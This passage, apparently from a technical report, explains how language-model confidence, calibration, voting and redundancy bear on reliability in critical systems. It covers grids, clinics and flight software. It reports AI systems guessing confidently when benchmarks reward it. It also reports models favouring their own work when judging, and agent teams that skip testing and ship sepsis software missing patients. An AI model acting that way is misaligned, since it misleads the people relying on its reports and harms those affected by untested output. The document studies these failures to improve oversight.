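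A probe is a small formula that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Engineers collect questions with known answers, record the activations as the model answers them, and fit the formula to predict whether each answer was right. Running the probe adds almost no computation, but building it requires labelled examples, and both steps require access to the model's internals. Probes tend to fail under distribution shift, because a pattern that marks wrong answers to trivia questions may not mark wrong answers about switchgear.

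### Semantic entropy

The remaining method asks the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead of words. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the question, with the model's usual randomness switched on.
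2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "Breaker 7" implies "breaker 7 or 9", but not the reverse, so those two go in different groups.
3. Find the share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of the answers in each group and calculate

SE = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Suppose an operator asks the grid adviser which breaker isolates a line. Six answers mean breaker 7, three mean breaker 9 and one means breaker 12. The semantic entropy is

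−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy of exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings, all meaning breaker 7 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Ten wordings, with meanings split 6, 3 and 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Ten wordings, each naming a different breaker | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Only the meanings, not the exact wordings, can distinguish these cases. An entropy of 0.90, like a breast-screening score, must be calibrated on past cases before it can be read as a probability.

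Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models and five sets of questions. Its average AUC was 0.79, meaning it rated a right answer as more certain than a wrong one 79% of the time. Entropy based on wording, P(True) and a probe all scored between 0.68 and 0.70. The gap may be smaller today, because the models tested are now old, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and P(True) improved with model size.

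Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation. The model must generate ten answers instead of one, and if they all differ, grouping them by meaning can take 45 comparisons in each direction. The grouping can also go wrong. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

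The most important failure for safety is a mistake the model makes every time. If its training data included an outdated diagram that mislabels the breaker, all ten answers may agree on breaker 9, which would make the entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

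A model could avoid many false answers by writing "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text but can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the team's theorem implies that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Good calibration doesn't prevent these errors. A model with no information might correctly give each date a probability of 1/365, but whichever date it wrote would almost certainly be wrong.

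Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage that. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the team examined score answers this way.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. Counting only correct answers, the guessing model scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 false answers.

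Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule with the penalties expressed in points.

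For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Probability of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

With this penalty, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guessing model falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

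### Objections to the proposal

Several national exams already penalize wrong answers, and so do some specialized tests of hallucination, the usual name for a model's plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized tests can't outweigh the many mainstream ones that reward guessing, so the mainstream tests have to change. They also want tests to state the threshold openly, because a single model can then do best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious their model should be.

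OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the research, says that even better models will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer. Web search helps, but when it finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

A third objection is that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too crude, since some errors do far more harm than others. The researchers agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but say that it varies too much between uses for a general test. A grid operator knows its own uses, so it could set confidence thresholds according to the harm an error would cause, such as 75% for a question about a manual and 99.9% for one about a live line.

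The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under this grading. It doesn't measure how much of the problem the grading causes, since developers also train models in other ways. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026, so benchmarks have had little time to change.

A stated penalty also helps only if the model's confidence is informative and the model acts on it. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea by putting the payoffs in an existing model's prompt. A model may abstain more often after such a prompt without following the stated threshold, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) makes in its title.

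### Training with a calibration reward

Developers can also build the incentive into training, for example by giving a small reward for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

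*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first part depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average score is 0.49 for stating 70% and 0.40 for stating 100%. This result depends on squaring the difference between *q* and *c*. If the penalty were the plain distance between them, it would average 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.42 for stating 70%, so exaggerating would improve the score.

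The reward must also not encourage bad answers. With the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Combining it with a reward for correctness prevents this. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected total is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, and an absurd answer earns 0.

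The logarithmic score, another proper rule, fails this test. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, with no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, and honestly reported as such, then scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is lower than the absurd answer's score.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs to read. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including mathematics, science and trivia. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bands by confidence.

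| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUC, familiar | AUC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, before reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Asking, after right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities, after right-or-wrong reward | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Probe, after right-or-wrong reward | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
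| Asking, after calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward answered 63% of familiar questions correctly and had a calibration error of 37 points. Those figures are consistent with a model that states almost 100% confidence every time, which would also explain why its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument, because the grading was part of the training here and its effect could be measured.

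The calibration reward lowered accuracy on familiar questions only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. But the calibration error was seven times as high on unfamiliar questions, at 21 points, which could mean that answers marked 90% are right only 69% of the time. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Developers of the grid adviser would have to include storms in its training or measure its calibration error in storms separately.

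### Short questions in 2026

Some current models are well calibrated on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models for their confidence on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and tended to be underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by stating 50% every time. Two models beat the human tester, but one person is a weak baseline. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, though newer models were not always better.

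High accuracy doesn't mean that a model abstains when it should. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.5 answered a record 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. When it went beyond what it knew, it was wrong nearly nine times in ten. If that rate applies to all the questions it did not get right, it gave about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined about 5. With the penalty for a 75% threshold, which is 3 points per wrong answer, it would have scored 57 − 38 × 3 = −57, while a model that declined everything would have scored 0. GPT-5.5 might have declined more often if told about the penalty.

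Overconfidence also persists when models look up information. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave these confidence figures in the buried version:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
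|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 80–89% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 90–100% | 118 | 96 | 22 |

Answers in the top confidence band had an average confidence of 98.4%, but only 81.4% of them were right. A person who checked every answer marked below 90% would catch 4 of the 26 errors.

### Long answers and long tasks

A confidence figure for a short question has a clear meaning, because the answer is either right or wrong. But for a page of advice, "90%" could mean the probability that every claim is true, the share of claims that are true, or the probability that the main recommendation is sound.

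The chance that every claim on a page is true can be much lower than the chance that any one of them is. If a page makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

Farquhar and colleagues handled long answers by scoring each claim. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy. This separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But with two questions per claim, checking a biography with seven claims takes 42 extra answers. The method also can't detect a fact that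 the biography should have included but left out.

In work with many steps, a model's stated confidence also depends on when the model gives it. An estimate made before the task helps someone decide whether to assign it, and one made afterwards helps them decide whether to check the result. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, studied estimates made beforehand. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open geometry conjectures that it judged it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, it tried to settle the other 87.

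The estimates had an AUC of 0.714, so they were a useful but unreliable guide to which attempts would succeed. The model had already excluded the problems it thought hardest, which makes the remaining ones harder to rank. The agents in the Princeton study gave their confidence after finishing, and some agents' estimates predicted success little better than chance.

A single confidence figure for a grid switching plan is ambiguous in the same way. A plan could have a 90% chance of restoring supply and a 5% chance of overloading a line in the process. The operator needs both figures, and an answer of "90% confident" doesn't make either clear.

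### Conformal guarantees for text

Conformal prediction, described earlier for breast screening, needs a list of possible answers. Multiple-choice questions provide one, but free text doesn't. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a way round this in 2024, which removes doubtful claims until the rest meet a target. For a target of 90%, it works roughly like this:

1. Collect 99 past answers, split each into claims, and have people mark every claim true or false.
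2. Score each claim for confidence, for example by how often it recurs in other sampled answers.
3. For each past answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims. If the false claims score 0.3 and 0.6, the cut-off is just above 0.6.
4. Sort the 99 cut-offs, take the 90th smallest, and delete every claim in new answers that scores below it.

If new questions are exchangeable with the old ones, at least 90% of the shortened answers will contain no false claims. Poor confidence scores make the software delete more true claims.

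Storms, new model versions and attackers can all break exchangeability. An agent's own actions also break it, because each step depends on the earlier ones. A wrong action early in a task can lead to situations that never occurred in the calibration data.

The guarantee also covers only the claims that remain. Suppose the adviser writes "Open breaker 7" and "First confirm that the repair crew has left the line", and the software deletes the second sentence because its score is low. Everything left may be true, but the advice is now more dangerous. A critical system would have to keep or remove such linked statements together.

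### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Clinics in Nairobi have tested a language model that gives graded warnings instead of percentages. Penda Health runs the clinics, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit. It runs whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as diagnosis or medication, and returns one of three results:

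- **Green.** A tick appears, meaning that the model found no concerns.
- **Yellow.** A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
- **Red.** A window opens, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

The clinician makes every decision. If the tool fails, the clinic can continue as it did before, so the clinician is also the fallback.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given about half its clinicians access to the tool. For the others, the tool ran with its output hidden, so the researchers could see what it would have shown. Physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The table gives the reduction in errors in the main study period, and the share of visits with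 an error for each final colour.

| | Reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Errors after red | Errors after yellow | Errors after green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

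The colours mainly express severity. The model is prompted to return a colour as the "alert severity level", with a reason and a suggested action. Korom and colleagues also describe red as covering a high probability of harm, so the colour partly reflects probability, but it is not a calibrated confidence figure. Severity is a sensible basis for interrupting someone. A 5% chance of meningitis deserves a red alert, while a follow-up date that is certainly missing may deserve only a yellow one.

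Clinicians could still mistake the colours for a measure of confidence. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, and these were silent failures. For investigations, the colour was unrelated to the error rate. In one case, the tool gave no safer alternative when a clinician prescribed a drug unsuitable for early pregnancy.

Alerts also help only if people act on them. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. After Penda made the tool faster and coached its staff, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda had to adjust the alert thresholds because clinicians began to ignore the tool when it raised too many alerts.

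The error reductions were measured from written notes, which the tool encouraged clinicians to make longer, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. Pairs of physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. With the tool, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

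A later trial of the tool measured patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

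The tool again improved the notes, and reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. An expert panel rated the advice in 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged that their decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so clinicians often did not change what they did even when the alert was good.

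## Voting and redundancy, from flight software to language models

If an operator can't tell from a model's confidence which answers are wrong, they could ask several models the same question and act on the majority answer. Engineers call this redundancy and have long used it to build dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail. How well it works depends on how often the parts fail together.

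### Why spare parts work

Suppose an aircraft has three altitude sensors, each of which fails on one flight in 1,000, and a voter that accepts any reading two of them share. The voter loses its correct majority only if at least two sensors fail on the same flight. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, and for *p* = 0.001 the chance of this is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003,

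or about three flights in a million. The three sensors together fail over 300 times less often than one.

It is fair to assume that parts that wear out fail independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this assumption does not automatically hold for design faults in software. Three copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs, so voting among them does not protect against those mistakes.

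In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of a program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. A simpler form compares two versions and switches to a safe state when they disagree. The Airbus A310 has used this simpler form for its wing flaps, which disconnect if the two programs' outputs differ too much. Swedish State Railways has used it for signals around Gothenburg, which turn red if the programs disagree.

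### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

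Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126, given the published failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. At the 99% confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults that had been analysed involved students at both universities. For example, one condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by testing whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

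Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give the average failure rate for groups of three versions, which can be set against the rate that independence would predict:

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One version, average | 700 |
| Three versions, measured | About 40 |
| Three versions, if failures were independent | About 1 |

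Three versions were therefore about 17 times as reliable as one, but a designer who assumed the versions failed independently would have expected an improvement of more than 600 times.

The reply was part of a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, an early advocate of N-version programming and co-author of the fault taxonomy described earlier, and his former students argued that the experiment had used a casual programming process and inadequate testing. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiment at UCLA had found few shared faults.

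Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures coincided. Programs with different faults can still fail together, because the same difficult input can trigger those faults. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of their critics had taken part. It used a method close to the one the critics preferred, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

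Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, but they concluded only that the benefits of N-version programming may be smaller than the theory predicts. They advised against relying on it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

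### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. Let *θ* be the difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaging over all inputs gives

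P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

E[*θ*] is the average failure rate, so the first term is the estimate an engineer would get by assuming independence. The second term, the variance, measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose all failures fall on 2% of inputs, and each program fails on half of those. The average failure rate is 1%, so the independent estimate for two programs failing together is 0.01%. The true figure is 2% × 0.5², or 0.5%, which is fifty times as high. The table compares this with other ways of reaching the same average:

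| Where the failures fall | One program fails | Two fail together | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, 1% of the time | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% of inputs, 10% of the time | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% of inputs, 50% of the time | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% of inputs, 80% of the time | 1% | 0.8% | 1.12% |

Voting doesn't improve the system in the third row and makes it slightly worse in the fourth. A majority vote helps only on inputs that a typical program gets right more often than not.

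Comparing two programs can help even where voting doesn't. In the third row, the two programs disagree on 1% of inputs, and the system can switch to a fallback each time. Undetected errors fall from 1% to at most 0.5%. This supports the A310 and railway designs, but only if a safe fallback exists.

### Language models that share mistakes

Different companies' language models learn from overlapping text, which is a reason to expect shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured these in more than 350 models by counting how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had chosen the same wrong option.

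| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both give the correct answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong. If the rest is real, the accurate models a designer would most like to combine also share the most mistakes.

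Shared mistakes make voting less effective. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote gave weak models as much weight as strong ones, so a smaller panel of the stronger models might have done better.

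Adding more models may not help much either. A paper listed among the references of *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) has the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If every pair among *n* judges has errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this comes to about two. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

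### N-version programming with coding agents

N-version programming costs far less when language models write the dozens of versions instead of human teams. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification, using five coding agents with 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

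In the million-case test, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

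Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they present as strong evidence for the method. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which a designer could have removed with more testing. The 5,452 groups that still failed did so an average of 416 times, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed nearly all the individual mistakes, but not the shared one when two of the three programs contained it.

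*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems covering a wider range of tasks. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

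Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the model helped most. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. This is a problem for critical systems, which need their safeguards most in unusual conditions.

### A million steps without an error

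The best case for voting comes from a system called MAKER. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, so a model that makes one error per 1,000 moves would make about a thousand errors.

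MAKER makes a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, and then passes the new position to the next call.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes agree on a single alternative, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after *a* votes against it, it has *a* + *k* votes in favour, and that sequence has probability *p*<sup>*a*+*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*a*</sup>. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*<sup>*a*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*a*+*k*</sup>. The first is always (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the second, so

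P(right answer wins) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

For *p* = 0.999, the lead has a dramatic effect:

| Required lead, *k* | Chance of error per move | Expected errors in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,050 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 0.001 | 99.9% |

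Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

The steps have to be small because votes must match. If each call made 1,000 moves, only about 37% of the answers would be entirely right, and the wrong ones would differ in many ways. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

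The calculation also assumes that errors on a given move are independent between calls. Meyerson and colleagues found that this was not quite true, because the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which tended to come from faulty reasoning. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had favoured a wrong answer on even one move, requiring a larger lead would have made MAKER more likely to choose it.

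### Whether critical tasks look like the puzzle

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The position contains everything the model needs, each move has one right answer under the supplied strategy, and a program can compare two answers exactly. A short conventional program could solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan. They leave open which important problems people can break into such steps.

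Much of the grid adviser's work differs from the disk puzzle. When a storm damages several lines, the operator needs a diagnosis from incomplete readings, and nobody can supply the strategy beforehand. Several switching plans may be acceptable, so votes may split between good answers. Unlike the disks, the grid also changes while the models vote.

Voting suits some smaller tasks better, such as extracting line numbers from a maintenance note. The adviser needs only the note, and software can compare the answers exactly. A language model is useful here because ordinary code would struggle with the varied wording. Voting would catch occasional slips, such as a dropped digit, but not a wrong number written by the contractor, because every call would use the same note.

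Passing only the current position between steps also means that if one vote goes wrong, the next call receives a false position and has no history to check it against. *LEAD* (2026), which tests similar one-step methods on Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle with sliding checkers, uses the phrase "no-recovery bottleneck" in its full title. In a physical system, a fresh sensor reading after each action could reveal such an error, but the action may already have done harm.

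### A second model as a checker

A checker only has to find mistakes in an answer, not produce one, but a model may accept a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues simulated this by marking other models' answers against those of one model, the judge. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Stronger models lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

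Models can be poor judges of their own work as well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that reviews its own draft may therefore approve it for the wrong reasons.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites a theoretical result showing that, without new outside information, a chain of agents can do no better than one ideal decision-maker with the same information. Real models are not ideal, so a second model can still catch an arithmetic error, but it can't reveal that the diagram both models used is out of date. Pan and colleagues also warn that agents built on the same model often fail together, so engineers can't multiply their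 individual failure rates to get the chance that all of them fail.

Agents may also check less when they work in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set, which would bring the average to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

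With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

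Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, peer review among programmers and review by the manager, and also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The underlying problem was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

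In the most reliable remedy, the manager appointed one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The safety lead brought back testing and repair. The document hardly affected testing or repair, but seems to have worked by making the agents' decisions more cautious.

The study covers only Claude models, and the three behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task. Another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested and fixed the software. It had to quote evidence, but it also had each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments. Still, the remedy is easy to copy. For the grid adviser, one checker could be responsible for testing the complete switching plan and have the authority to block it, instead of several reviewers each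 checking one part.

### Diversity that makes a difference

Littlewood and Miller later extended the Eckhardt and Lee model to programs developed by different methods. If an input has difficulty *θ*<sub>A</sub> for one method and *θ*<sub>B</sub> for the other, then

P(both fail) = E[*θ*<sub>A</sub>] × E[*θ*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method fails half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest. If the 2% is the same for both, they fail together on 0.5% of all inputs, as before. If the two sets don't overlap, the methods never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Designers should therefore look for a second method with different weaknesses, even if it is less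 accurate overall.

One way to avoid shared errors is to use different information. A repair crew, for example, can read the label on a breaker instead of relying on the models' diagram. For legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends giving a model relevant source texts, known as grounding, over taking a vote. Two models that share a source also share its errors, so the second source has to be separate.

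Using different methods also helps if they differ in more than appearance. Ron and colleagues' experiment produced 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. A language model differs much more from a power-flow program, which calculates the load on each power line from the laws of electricity. The power-flow program can't interpret a maintenance note, but it won't miss an overload because a plan is well written.

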